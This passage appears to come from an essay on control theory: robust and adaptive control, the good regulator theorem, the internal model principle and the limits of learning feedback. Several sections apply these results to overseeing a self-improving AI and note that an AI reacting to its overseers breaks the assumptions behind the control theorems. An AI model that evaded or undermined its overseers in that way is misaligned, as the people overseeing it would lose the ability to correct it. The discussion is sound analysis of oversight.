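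Most real controllers cannot measure the whole state and must estimate it, for example with a Kalman filter. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed by counterexample that the margins are no longer guaranteed when the controller relies on a Kalman filter's estimate.

His plant has two internal variables, one input and one noisy measurement. The designer chooses a number q for how heavily to penalise errors in the output, and a number σ for how strong to assume the random disturbances are. Let m be the true strength of the input divided by the strength in the model, so that m = 1 if the model is right. Doyle shows that the loop can be stable only if

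1 + (1 − m)df > 0, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q).

So m must stay below 1 + 1/(df). With q and σ both equal to 1, the loop fails if the input is about 6 per cent stronger than expected. With both at 10,000, it fails if the input is about a hundredth of 1 per cent stronger. Still larger values can make the margin arbitrarily small, even though the controller is always optimal for the model.

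The fragility comes from optimising for a single model. The plant itself isn't especially hard to control. In theory, a simple controller that responds to the present error and its rate of change can stabilise it as long as the input has at least a third of its expected strength. Doyle adds that assuming more noise, or putting less weight on the effort of control, makes the design in his example more fragile, although engineers had often made these changes in the hope of making designs less sensitive to error.

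An optimal controller is not necessarily robust, but the designer can include robustness in what is optimised. The robust stability test limits the peak of |W| × |T| over all frequencies. Such a peak is called the H-infinity norm, and H-infinity control looks for the controller that minimises a peak of this kind. Zames founded the field with *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity* (1981), which also showed that uncertainty about the plant reduces how much feedback can achieve. According to Doyle's *Robust and optimal control* (1996), the first general solution, in 1984, required heavy computation and produced complicated controllers. Keith Glover and Doyle later found much simpler formulas, which resembled those of LQG.

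LQG minimises an average over random noise, while the newer H-infinity control guards against the worst possible disturbance. Doyle concedes that designing for the worst case would seem misguided if it did not let engineers handle disturbances and modelling errors with the same mathematics. He writes that he and his colleagues "compromised on performance to get one norm that let us do everything".

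A real machine usually has several separate sources of error, such as a valve of uncertain strength, a sensor with an uncertain delay and a beam of uncertain stiffness. An engineer who lumps them into a single Δ has to allow for interactions that could not happen, such as a valve error that depends on the sensor's signal. *Structured Uncertainty in Control System Design* (Doyle, 1985) reviews a way of keeping the errors separate, using a quantity called the structured singular value, or μ (mu). Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare define μ as 1 divided by the size of the smallest combination of errors, each confined to its own component, that would bring the loop to the edge of instability. If μ is 0.5, errors have to be twice as large as the engineer allowed for before any combination of them can make the loop unstable. With a single lumped Δ, μ reduces to the peak of |W| × |T|.

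### Where the bound comes from

All these methods take W as given. Engineers get it partly from physics and partly from experiments.

Physics helps when the engineer knows what the model leaves out. Dahleh and colleagues describe a flexible beam with a motor at one end and a sensor that tracks the tip. A controller designed for a rigid beam settles in a fraction of a second in the model but performs badly in practice, because it acts fast enough to make the beam bend. The designers know roughly how the beam bends, so they keep the rigid model and put the bending into W, which peaks at about 15, or 1,500 per cent, near the beam's natural frequency of vibration. The original controller fails the test at frequencies between about 3 and 70 radians per second, so they replace it with one that passes but takes minutes to settle. This is more cautious than necessary, since the same design made twenty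 times faster would still pass, but even that would be much slower than the original.

An engineer can find W by experiment even when the physics is poorly understood. Doyle and colleagues suggest measuring the plant's response at a range of frequencies, repeating the experiment several times, fitting a nominal model to the results, and choosing a W large enough to cover the scatter. An engineer who knows a range for each physical constant can replace some measurements with calculations. Schuster (2023), in *Multivariable Robust Control*, plots the relative error for 27 combinations of a plant's gain, speed of response and delay, and fits a smooth curve as the limit. This limit rises from 0.2 for slow signals to 2.5 for fast ones.

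The next measurement may exceed a limit that only just covers the data, so engineers also leave a margin. In the delay example, setting c to 5 keeps |W| × |T| below 0.5, so the loop would tolerate errors twice as large, including any delay up to 0.2 seconds. Doyle and colleagues show that a margin also helps performance. If a controller passes the stability test and meets its accuracy target on the nominal plant, each by a factor of two, it will meet that target for every plant in the set.

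None of this proves that the true plant belongs to the set. Doyle and colleagues say that a model should ideally cover everything the real system could do, but that a finite number of experiments obviously cannot ensure this. They conclude that control design will always require a "leap of faith". The leap is reasonable in ordinary engineering because the engineer usually knows a good deal about similar machines and can influence how the plant is built. Doyle and colleagues note that engineers build most systems to respond as proportionally and consistently as possible, partly because such systems are easier to control.

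If the true plant lies outside the set, the theorem gives no guarantee. The loop might still be stable, because loops often tolerate somewhat more uncertainty than a conservative test certifies, but it might also fail quickly. For example, the loop with c = 10 passed the test for delays of up to 0.1 seconds. If the real delay is 0.2 seconds, the output oscillates around the set point, with each swing nearly twice as large as the one before and a full cycle every three quarters of a second. The original calculation was correct for the set it assumed, so the engineer would have found no sign of this problem in it.

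### What a bound on the error does not replace

Besides a true W, the engineer needs a nominal model, which can be crude, and a controller that stabilises it. The engineer must also know two facts, because more feedback cannot make up for not knowing them.

An engineer must know, among other things, the direction in which the input acts. Suppose the output changes at a rate ku, where u is the input and k is either +1 or −1. An exercise in both Doyle and colleagues' book and Dahleh and colleagues' notes asks whether one controller can stabilise the system in both cases. No fixed linear controller can, because an input that pushes the output back toward the set point in one case drives it away in the other. So an engineer can cope with an input whose strength is uncertain by a factor of a hundred, as in the earlier example, but not with one whose sign is unknown, though a controller that learns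 might do better.

The other is the number of unstable modes, which are patterns of behaviour that grow on their own, as the temperature does in the house with crossed wires. The test assumes that the true plant has the same unstable modes as the model. A small example shows why this matters. Suppose that the model is

dy/dt = −y + u,

so that deviations fade, while the true plant is

dy/dt = y + u,

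so that they grow. Both enlarge or shrink a steady tone by exactly the same factor at every frequency, and differ only in its timing. The relative error between them is never more than 2. With the controller u = −0.5y, the product |W| × |T| is never more than two thirds, so the error is within its limit and the test appears to guarantee stability. In fact the true loop obeys dy/dt = 0.5y, and any deviation doubles about every 1.4 seconds.

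An engineer who isn't sure how many modes are unstable can use a different kind of uncertainty set, which allows a mode to change from fading to growing. For a plant that obeys dy/dt = ay + u, the controller u = −10y stabilizes the plant for every a below 10, positive or negative. The engineer doesn't need to know whether the plant is stable on its own, but still needs to know a limit on how fast y could grow without control.

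## Does a controller have to contain a model of what it controls?

The thermostat described earlier contains no description of the house it heats. The theorems people sometimes cite as evidence that a good controller must contain a model of its plant prove less than that, and they don't all prove the same thing. They therefore don't establish the further claim that people can't control a system nobody understands.

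### Requisite variety

The oldest of them is the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Ashby explained it with a game played on a table of letters. An opponent, who stands for the disturbances, picks a row. The controller, which Ashby called the regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome.

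| Disturbance | Response I | Response II | Response III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | f | e |
| 2 | b | a | f |
| 3 | c | b | a |
| 4 | d | c | b |
| 5 | e | d | c |
| 6 | f | e | d |

The regulator tries to make the outcome vary as little as possible. If it always picks column I, any of the six letters can come up. It can reduce these to two by answering rows 1, 2 and 3 with columns I, II and III, which always gives *a*, and rows 4, 5 and 6 in the same way, which always gives *d*. No strategy can reduce them to one, because no letter appears twice in the same column, so the three columns can produce a given letter for at most three of the six rows.

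The general law uses entropy, written H, which measures in bits how unpredictable something is. A choice among N equally likely options has an entropy of log₂N. Let D be the disturbance, R the response and Z the outcome. If no column repeats a letter, then anyone who knows the response can work out the disturbance from the outcome, and the outcome from the disturbance. So the two are equally unpredictable given the response, and

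H(Z) ≥ H(Z given R) = H(D given R) ≥ H(D) − H(R).

If all six rows of the table are equally likely, H(D) is 2.58 bits and H(R) is at most 1.58 bits. At least 1 bit must remain, which equals the uncertainty between *a* and *d*.

This is a limit on control authority, meaning how strongly, and in how many independent ways, the controller can change the plant's state. A regulator that understood the table perfectly would still be left with two outcomes. The limit also depends on the number of disturbances, not on how complicated the plant is. If the plant itself absorbs most disturbances, the columns of its table contain many repeated letters, and a few responses may be enough.

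### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) introduced the good regulator theorem and claimed that it changed the making of models "from optional to compulsory". Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* presents the theorem as a stronger version of Ashby's law, since it requires a regulator to have a representation of the system as well as enough responses.

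Their proof starts with the state of the system, S, which together with the response R determines the outcome Z. A regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each response in each state, and it is successful if the entropy of the outcome, H(Z), is as low as possible. Suppose a successful regulator's responses to the same state sometimes lead to one outcome and sometimes to another. Shifting some probability toward whichever outcome is already more common would make the outcomes more lopsided and lower the entropy, which is impossible because the entropy is already at its minimum. So all the responses the regulator uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome, and it can always use just one of them without raising the entropy.

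The simplest successful regulator therefore assigns one response to each state. Conant and Ashby call this assignment a model of the system. They accept that other regulators may do just as well without being models, but call those unnecessarily complex.

The best strategy in the table game is a model in this sense, although a player could follow it from a list of six instructions without seeing the letters. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that even a regulator that just copied the state to its output would count. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the state perfectly, whereas much of what people usually mean by modelling is working out the state from limited evidence. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that a regulator that responded in the same way to every state could count too. Low entropy also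 need not mean good outcomes. In the table, a regulator could restrict the outcome to *b* and *e* just as successfully even if they were the two disasters.

The theorem has little to do with ordinary feedback. It covers only regulators that do as well as possible, and a thermostat that lets the house settle at 19.5 °C on a cold day isn't one of them. Conant and Ashby considered acting on errors a primitive method. In their example, once a cow's blood has cooled, its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. Ordinarily, though, the cow's skin senses the cold air and its body responds before the blood temperature falls. They mainly had in mind this more advanced regulation, which acts on the cause of the error.

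According to *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, the 1970 paper has more than 1,700 citations, and people still disagree about whether it shows what its title claims. It doesn't show this if "model" means something one could use to predict how the system behaves.

### When a regulator needs a model

Wentworth looked for conditions under which a regulator would have to keep a model. In an example in the spirit of his answer, an inspector tests a machine in the morning and leaves a note for a colleague, who learns in the afternoon what a repair would cost. A breakdown would cost £100, so the colleague should pay for the repair if its price is less than £100 times the probability of a breakdown. If repairs always cost £50, the inspector only has to write whether to repair the machine. If the price could be anything up to £100, the inspector has to write down the probability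 itself. If the note were the same for 30 per cent and 31 per cent, the colleague would make the wrong decision in one of the two cases whenever the price was between £30 and £31.

Wentworth's theorem applies to a regulator that makes the best possible decisions and stores as little information as it can. Its information arrives in stages, so it must store some of what arrives early. Later information determines which task it faces, and the possible tasks must be varied enough that any two different conclusions from the earlier evidence would require different decisions in at least one task. Under these four conditions, the regulator's memory must contain the probability of each possible state given the earlier evidence, and nothing else, although it may encode these probabilities in any form.

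The proof uses the same reasoning as the example. If the memory treated two different conclusions as the same, the controller would get some task wrong, and if it treated two identical conclusions as different, it would be storing more than it needs. The argument doesn't apply to the thermostat because it has only one task and no memory.

### The internal model principle

In 1976, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a theorem in control engineering called the **internal model principle**. It concerns linear systems in which a controller has to remove an error completely despite a disturbance that never goes away, and has to keep doing so even if the plant differs slightly from the engineer's description. Such a controller must act on the measured error and must contain a generator of the disturbance, which is something that can produce a signal of the same form without any input.

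On the −5 °C day, the house needs 1,000 watts more than the 4,000 that the thermostat supplies when the room is at 20 °C. The thermostat alone can supply them only while some error remains, so the owner adds the integral term of a PID controller. Let the heater also deliver z watts, where

dz/dt = K × (20 − T)

and K is a positive constant. Once everything has settled, z is no longer changing, so T must be exactly 20. At that point the integrator receives no error and goes on delivering 1,000 watts.

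An integrator with no input can hold any constant, which makes it a generator of constant disturbances. In the poorly insulated house, which needs 5,000 watts on a 0 °C day, the same integrator also settles at 1,000 watts.

The owner could instead add 1,000 watts to the fixed supply. That would also bring the house to exactly 20 °C, but only if it loses exactly 200 watts per degree. If it lost 210 watts per degree, it would settle about an eighth of a degree too cold. This is why the theorem requires the controller to work even when the description of the plant is slightly wrong. Without that condition, a controller with no generator could succeed if its fixed supply happened to be calculated correctly.

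The rule about loop gain explains why the generator must match the disturbance. Feedback divides a steady disturbance of a given frequency by 1 + L, so it removes the disturbance completely only if L is infinite at that frequency. An integrator can remove a constant disturbance because a constant has a frequency of zero, and the integrator's response, c/ω, grows without limit as ω approaches zero. But its response is finite at a frequency of once a day, so some of the daily swing in outside temperature remains indoors. To remove it, the controller needs an oscillator with a period of 24 hours. The engineer must know the period, but not how large the swing is or when it peaks. The same principle applies to a moving set point. To follow a steadily moving target without falling behind, a telescope needs a generator of steady motion in its loop.

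So the internal model is a model of the disturbance and the set point, not of the whole plant, and the same form of integrator can serve in a house, a ship or a chemical works. Separately, engineers need to know enough about each plant to keep the loop stable, as the previous section described. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that this principle and the good regulator theorem both define "internal model" so permissively that the term covers systems that don't use one. An integrator is certainly a minimal model of the weather, since it represents only that the weather might stay the same.

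### Agents with many goals

The theorem by Richens and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, concerns a much richer model. Their world model is an estimate of the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, for every combination of the three. They prove that an agent's behaviour must encode such a model if the agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals. (Usage varies. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds the term applied to video generators and learned simulators as well, and points out that a world model need not capture every aspect of its environment.)

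The environment in the theorem has finitely many states, and the agent can see the current one. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

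The proof extracts the model by offering the agent choices. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with a probability p that we don't know. We ask the agent to press the button 100 times, and let it choose between two ways of succeeding: either the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The agent's first action reveals its choice. When r is small, an ideal agent bets on "more than r", and as we raise r it eventually switches. If it switches at r = 30, then p must be about 0.3. An agent that falls short of the ideal may switch a little too early or too late. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate is wrong by at most

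√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For p = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error limit is about 0.07. Longer goals require a more accurate model, even from an agent that often fails. But for a rare event with a probability of 0.001, the same n and δ give an error limit of about 0.005. This is larger than the probability itself, so the agent need not have learned that the event can happen.

The result depends on goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that only tries to bring about the next state can do so perfectly while its behaviour reveals nothing definite about these probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes,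 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state. The goals must still concern the real state of the world, because an agent whose goals concern only its observations need not know the world behind them.

Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, contains the model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

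### Can a simple controller manage a complicated plant?

Beren Millidge claims in his essay *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025; RSI is recursive self-improvement) that controllers are often much simpler than their plants. None of these theorems contradicts him, because the number of responses a controller needs and the generator it must contain both depend on the disturbances. If self-improvement pushes an AI's values steadily in one direction, a correction that grows until the drift stops could be enough, even if the overseers don't know what causes the drift. Overseers who can tolerate a small remaining error don't even need a correction that grows this way, as long as the loop stays stable with a high gain.

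But a thermostat has only one job, while overseers have to judge whatever a new AI does next, in situations they can't list beforehand. That makes them much closer to Wentworth's regulator with its many tasks, or to the general agents of Richens and colleagues. Those theorems suggest that doing such a job nearly as well as possible takes a detailed model. Millidge can reply that overseers need only do it well enough, or that they can reduce it to a few measurements, though they would then have to find the right ones. Francis and Wonham also assume that the controller doesn't affect the disturbance, just as a thermostat doesn't affect the weather. An AI that reacted to its overseers would violate that assumption.

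Richens and colleagues suggest that if a capable AI's behaviour encodes an accurate world model, people who know less than the AI could extract the model and use it to check the AI's plans. They acknowledge that this needs algorithms that scale far beyond their experiment. Another difficulty is that their procedure takes the agent's goal as given and works out what the environment is like. The overseers in Millidge's loop want to know the AI's values, which are closer to the goal than to the environment.

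### The controller's model and the designer's

Even a proof that every good controller contains a model would not settle whether its builders must understand the plant. The robust controller u = −Ky in the previous section contains a single number. The engineer can trust it because they know the input's direction and know its strength to within a factor of a hundred, but none of this knowledge is in the controller. An LQG controller, by contrast, contains an explicit model that its engineers wrote down. A cow regulates its temperature with whatever model its nervous system has, and farmers don't need to understand that model.

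The understanding requirement is a claim about what the builders know. The good regulator theorem and the simplicity of thermostats concern only what is in the regulator, so the theorem can't support the requirement and thermostats can't refute it. People who design thermostats know a lot about heat, and they can leave nearly all of that knowledge out of the device because they have already used it to decide that the device will work.

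This distinction matters most if the controller is an AI. Millidge expects that the relatively "dumb" systems overseeing a superintelligence may be the most advanced AI systems of the near future. Such an overseer could meet the requirements of any of the theorems by learning a detailed model of the system it watches, but the people who trained it could be unable to read that model. They would then have to rely on tests to decide whether to trust the overseer with a system more capable than any it had watched before. Yudkowsky and Soares object to the same situation, but with the superintelligence in place of the overseer.

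## Can a controller learn an unknown system while controlling it?

A robust controller keeps the same settings throughout. In **adaptive control**, the controller changes its settings as it learns about the plant, so it might work even when much less is known at the start. An AI overseer would be an adaptive controller if it learned a model of the system it was watching and used that model to correct the system.

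### Estimate, act, repeat

Suppose that a plant's deviation from its set point, y, changes from one time step to the next according to

yₜ₊₁ = θyₜ + uₜ + wₜ₊₁,

where u is the controller's input, w is random noise and θ (theta) is a number that the controller doesn't know. If θ is 2, a deviation doubles at every step unless something stops it.

After each step, the controller subtracts the input it applied from the new output. This leaves θyₜ plus noise, so dividing by yₜ gives an estimate of θ. As measurements accumulate, the controller combines them by least squares, choosing the θ that minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and measured outputs. It then sets the input to minus the estimate times y, which would cancel the deviation if the estimate were exact. Engineers call this approach certainty equivalence, because the controller acts as if its estimates were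 certain.

For example, suppose θ is 2, y starts at 1, and the controller's first guess for θ is 0. The controller does nothing at first, and with noise of 0.1 the output rises to 2.1. The estimate is now 2.1, so the controller applies −4.41. With noise of −0.1, the output becomes −0.31. Combining the two measurements gives an estimate of 1.98. The second measurement counts for more because the deviation was larger relative to the noise, so an adaptive controller learns fastest when the plant is furthest from its target.

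This works for any θ, whereas a fixed rule u = −Ky works only if θ is within 1 of K. *Robust stabilization of discrete-time linear systems requires nonlinear dynamic feedback* (2026) proves a more general result. For some bounded sets of linear plants, no fixed rule based on the present state can stabilise every plant in the set, but a controller with memory can. An engineer could stabilise any one of these plants if she knew which one she had.

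Learning can also add little error. A controller that knew θ from the beginning would leave only the noise in the output. *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism* (Guo, 2002) reports that the total squared error beyond that noise, when the controller has to learn θ, grows no faster than the logarithm of time. That logarithm only doubles between a thousand steps and a million.

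### Finding out which way to push

No fixed linear controller can cope with an input that might act in either direction. According to *Funnel control of nonlinear systems* (2020), the control theorist Stephen Morse conjectured that no smooth adaptive controller could do it either. The mathematician Roger Nussbaum disproved the conjecture in 1983.

The simplest case is a plant that obeys dy/dt = bu, where b is either +1 or −1. *An extension of the Georgiou-Smith example* (2014) gives Nussbaum's control law as

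u = ζ² cos(ζ) y, with dζ/dt = y².

The number ζ (zeta) grows as long as y isn't zero. As it grows, the cosine keeps changing sign, so the controller pushes in one direction and then the other, harder each time.

To see why this process must end, multiply the plant's equation by 2y, which gives the rate at which y² changes. Since y² is also the rate at which ζ grows, adding up the changes from ζ = 0 gives

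y² = y₀² + 2b ∫ s² cos(s) ds,

where y₀ is the starting value and the integral runs from 0 to ζ. The integral swings between positive and negative values that get larger without limit. If ζ grew forever, the right-hand side would sooner or later become negative, whichever sign b has. But y² can't be negative, so ζ must level off, and it can only do that if y goes to zero.

The output may move far from zero before it settles there. Suppose b is −1 and y starts at 1. The controller happens to push in the right direction at first, and y falls to about 0.26. But the cosine changes sign before y reaches zero, so the controller pushes the wrong way and y climbs to 6.4. It falls to zero only after the cosine changes sign again.

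The output can deviate much further when the plant is unstable, meaning that its deviations grow by themselves. In *Adaptive Stabilization of Linear Systems Via Switching Control*, Fu and Barmish (1986) simulated a related controller on such a plant. The output started at 1 and peaked at 300,000 before it settled. Brogliato (1992) calls the behaviour of Nussbaum's scheme before it settles "quite violent". The theorem guarantees that the output will stay bounded and eventually reach zero, but not that it will stay below the level at which a machine breaks.

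Measurement noise can make the controller go back to trying both directions. ζ grows with the square of the measured output, so a small persistent sensor error can keep it growing. Fu and Barmish show this in a simulation with a small, rapidly oscillating sensor error.

### The X-15 and the Rohrs counterexample

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew from dense air to the edge of space. The same movement of a control surface has a large effect in dense air and almost none at high altitude, so a fixed gain would not suit the whole flight. The third X-15 carried an adaptive system, Honeywell's MH-96. It raised its own gains until the controls began to oscillate slightly, and it was designed to then hold the gains near that level.

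The system had been flying for almost six years when, on 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance degraded the plane's controls during the climb. The pilot, Michael Adams, let the plane drift off its heading, and it went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. He recovered from the spin, but the plane then began to pitch violently up and down. The adaptive system should have lowered its gain as the air got denser, but the oscillation prevented this. The plane broke up, killing Adams.

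The accident board attributed the loss of control to distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo, and found that the electrical disturbance had added to Adams's workload. It blamed the adaptive system for the break-up that followed. Control engineers have since treated the flight as a warning against using adaptive controllers without a proof of when they remain stable.

By the end of the 1970s theorists had such proofs. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985, first version 1982) showed how much the proofs assumed in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. One crucial assumption in effect limits the lag in part of the loop to a quarter of a cycle at every frequency. In a real machine, the fast behaviour missing from the model adds to the lag.

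Rohrs and colleagues found that the part of the controller that adjusts its settings can have infinite gain, so even a bounded error can push the settings up without limit. This can happen under ordinary conditions, when the command oscillates at certain frequencies or when there is a persistent disturbance of any frequency, including a constant one. The loop gain then rises until the plant's unmodelled behaviour makes the loop unstable. They concluded that engineers could not use the published algorithms with confidence on real plants.

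A much simpler scheme drifts in the same way. The plant obeys dx/dt = x + u, with time in seconds, and the controller applies u = −ky, where y is the measured value of x and the gain k grows at the rate y². With a perfect sensor, k rises past 1, x goes to zero and k stops growing. If the sensor reads 0.1 too high, y settles near −0.1/(k − 1), which never reaches zero, so k keeps rising at the rate 0.01/(k − 1)². It reaches 20 after a little more than two and a half days. If a small unmodelled lag makes the loop unstable at that gain, the controller then fails. The measured error shrinks for nearly all of the time before the failure, so an operator watching it would think the system was getting better.

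### Repairs and what they assume

Engineers can stop the drift in this example by switching off the adaptation whenever y is smaller than the largest possible sensor error, but they must know how large that is. They can also cap k if they know a value high enough to stabilise the plant and low enough to keep the unmodelled lag harmless. Or they can make k decay slowly toward zero, which requires neither fact but leaves a small permanent error even when the sensor is perfect.

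Another fix is to give the plant commands that vary enough for the data to determine its parameters. Rohrs and colleagues accept that this lets the loop tolerate some modelling error, but warn that the tolerable error may be extremely small. They add that the commands must vary mostly at low frequencies, where the model is accurate. Engineers can also make the controller's settings change slowly compared with the plant. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, prove a condition under which such a loop is stable.

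Fu and Barmish wanted to avoid the enormous overshoots of controllers like Nussbaum's. Their method first computes a finite list of fixed controllers, chosen so that at least one works for each possible plant. The loop tries the first controller and checks whether the output decays fast enough. If it doesn't, the loop switches to the next. The switching stops within one pass through the list, and the largest deviation is at most a fixed multiple of the initial one. But the engineer must supply a bounded set that contains the true plant and a limit on how many internal variables the plant has. The set can't include plants with arbitrarily fast unmodelled behaviour.

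So adaptive control still needs an uncertainty set, and someone has to justify the assumption that the set contains the real plant. The set can be much larger than a fixed controller could handle, and the adaptive controller narrows it down while the plant is running.

### A completely unknown function

We might hope that a cleverer learning rule could manage with almost no assumptions. In 2000 Liang-Liang Xie and Lei Guo worked out how far any rule could go. Their plant obeys

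yₜ₊₁ = f(yₜ) + uₜ + wₜ₊₁,

where the noise w is bounded and the function f is completely unknown apart from a limit on how steep it is. For some numbers L and c, and for any two states x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| + c.

The constant c allows f to jump by a limited amount, and L is a generalised bound on its slope. The controller is not given c or the size of the noise, and it may use any rule based on its observations so far.

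Guo reports in his survey that a single feedback law can stabilise every plant in the class with slope bound L if and only if L is less than 3/2 + √2, or about 2.91. An engineer who knew f could cancel it exactly, however steep it was, so the limit comes entirely from having to learn f while controlling the plant.

The law that reaches this limit is simple. The controller finds the past state nearest to the present one, assumes that f has the same value here as it had there, and aims for the midpoint of the range of states visited so far. Yao (2026), in *Universal Stabilization with Six Records*, gives an example that shows where the number comes from. Let f(y) = Ly + 1, with no noise, and start at y = 0. While the output is rising, the nearest past state is the previous one, so the estimate of f is too low by L times the last increase. The next output is therefore

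yₜ₊₁ = yₜ/2 + L(yₜ − yₜ₋₁).

With L = 2, the outputs are 0, 1, 2.5, 4.25, 5.63 and 5.56. The output has stopped rising, and the controller is back among states it has already seen, where its estimates are good. With L = 3, the outputs are 0, 1, 3.5, 9.25, 21.9 and 48.8, and they go on rising. To find the dividing line, look for growth by a constant factor λ at each step, which requires

λ² − (L + ½)λ + L = 0.

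This has real solutions above 1 only when L is at least 3/2 + √2. For smaller L, the rise must turn into a fall. The example shows only that this law fails when f is too steep, but Xie and Guo proved that no other law does better.

The original version of the law stores every observation, but Yao shows that six are enough. His controller deletes a record if the records on either side of it are no more than 2R apart, where R is at least a sixth of the range visited so far. If seven records survived, the first and third would be more than 2R apart, as would the third and fifth, and the fifth and seventh. The seven would then span more than 6R, which is impossible because the range is at most 6R. In this problem, a very simple controller can reach the limit of what feedback can do, and no amount of memory or computation will take a controller past it.

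### When noise outruns learning

It seems easier to control a plant if we know the shape of its function and lack only one number. Suppose that the plant obeys

yₜ₊₁ = θf(yₜ) + uₜ + wₜ₊₁,

where f is known and grows like yᵇ for some power b, and only θ is unknown. Without noise, a single measurement reveals θ, and the controller can cancel the function from then on, however fast it grows. With Gaussian noise, Guo shows that the threshold is b = 4. The least-squares controller described above works for every b below 4. For b = 4 or more, whatever the controller does, there is some chance that the output runs away faster than exponentially.

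A rough calculation explains the 4. If the noise has a size of about 1, a measurement taken when the output is yₜ leaves an error of about 1/yₜᵇ in the estimate of θ. At the next step, the plant multiplies this error by yₜ₊₁ᵇ. So

yₜ₊₂ ≈ (yₜ₊₁/yₜ)ᵇ.

Suppose unlucky noise has produced outputs of 10 and then 100. If b = 3, the next outputs are about 1,000, 1,000 and 1, so the output is small again. If b = 4, they are about 10,000, 100 million and 10¹⁶, each the square of the one before.

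The estimate of θ gets better throughout this disaster. Its error is about one part in 10,000 after the first measurement, one in 100 million after the second and one in 10¹⁶ after the third. As Guo points out, the estimates converge to the truth and the plant runs away anyway. Each new output is so much larger than the last that the function magnifies the remaining error faster than the measurements reduce it. (In terms of logarithms, the approximation leads to the equation λ² − bλ + b = 0, which has real solutions only when b is at least 4.)

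### More to learn

Things get worse when there are more unknown numbers. Suppose that the plant's function is a sum of several powers of y, each with its own unknown multiplier. Guo gives a polynomial test that identifies combinations of powers that no feedback law can handle. Liu and Li (2020), in *Stabilizability Theorems on Discrete-time Nonlinear Uncertain Systems*, note that later work proved the test exact, and they extend the positive half to functions that merely grow no faster than such powers. If there are p terms and all the powers are close to the same value, the test puts the threshold for that value at

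(p + 1)^((p+1)/p) / p.

This is 4 for one unknown multiplier, 2.60 for two, 1.40 for ten and 1.06 for a hundred. With many unknowns, feedback can control almost nothing that grows faster than linearly.

The threshold also depends on what the controller doesn't know. If the strength and direction of the input are unknown as well, the threshold for a single power falls from 4 to 3, and *A Polynomial Criterion for Adaptive Stabilization of Discrete-Time Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (Liu, 2026) gives the exact rule for several powers. Liu's controller sends pulses into the plant to learn how it responds. *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent* (Liu, 2026) shows that the threshold drops to 3√3/2, or about 2.60, when the power b is itself uncertain. But if b must be one of a finite list of known values, the threshold is still 4. A controller can therefore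 handle a plant whose power is either 3 or 3.001, but not one whose power could be anything between them. So the width of the range of uncertainty doesn't reliably indicate how hard the plant is to control.

Raising the order has a similar effect when the function f is completely unknown. If f depends on the last two outputs instead of one, an inequality in Guo's survey rules out stabilisation once the slope bound reaches about 1.80. If f depends on the last three, the threshold is about 1.41. The survey leaves open whether feedback can stabilise the system for all slope bounds below these values.

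*A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems* (Liu, 2026) gives the exact threshold for plants whose state consists of d numbers that all affect each other. Even though the controller has an independent input for each number, the threshold falls toward 1 as d increases. It is below 1.141 for a hundred dimensions and below 1.020 for a thousand. A plant with a slope bound below 1 stays bounded without any control, so in high dimensions learning adds almost nothing. Roughly speaking, visited states on a line enclose the region between them, but in a space of many dimensions there is nearly always a new direction in which the plant can escape.

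The limit also depends on how plants are connected. *Feedback Capacity over Networks* (Li and Shi, 2017) shows that for a network of identical plants with an unknown function, the limit is 2.91 divided by the largest total weight of the connections into any one plant. If one plant receives signals from three others, each with a weight of 1, and no plant has a larger total, the limit is about 0.97.

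### How far the limits reach

These theorems concern the worst plant in a class. A particular plant with a slope of 5 may be easy to control, and knowledge that shrinks the class can raise the threshold. The growth-rate limit also depends on the plant growing fast nearly everywhere. *Is It Possible to Stabilize Discrete-time Parameterized Uncertain Systems Growing Exponentially Fast?* (Liu and Li, 2018) proves that a controller can stabilize a plant with one unknown multiplier even if the function grows exponentially over most states, as long as it grows more slowly than the fourth power on some fixed share of states, however small. Because of the noise, the output repeatedly has a chance of landing in this region of slower growth, and after enough landings in a row the controller regains control.

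The limits also assume that the controller acts at separate moments. Liu and Li note that when the controller acts continuously, engineers can stabilise a large class of plants however fast they grow, because the controller can respond before the output has moved far.

Nobody has written an AI system's values as a function with a known slope, so the theorems don't give a threshold for overseers. They do count against one version of the feedback reply, in which overseers start out knowing almost nothing and learn what they need as they go. The controllers in these theorems observe the plant's whole state and have unlimited computing power, yet they fail when the plant is too steep or has too many unknown parts. Such overseers would need to know beforehand that the system's behaviour varies in only a few ways, or that it changes gradually from one situation to the next. Yudkowsky and Soares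 could fairly ask how anyone would know that about a superintelligence without understanding it.

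## How do instability, delay and scarce information limit feedback?

The limits in the previous section came from having to learn about the plant while controlling it. Feedback also has limits that remain even when the engineer knows the plant well. These depend on how fast deviations grow, how late corrections arrive and how much information the sensors can provide.

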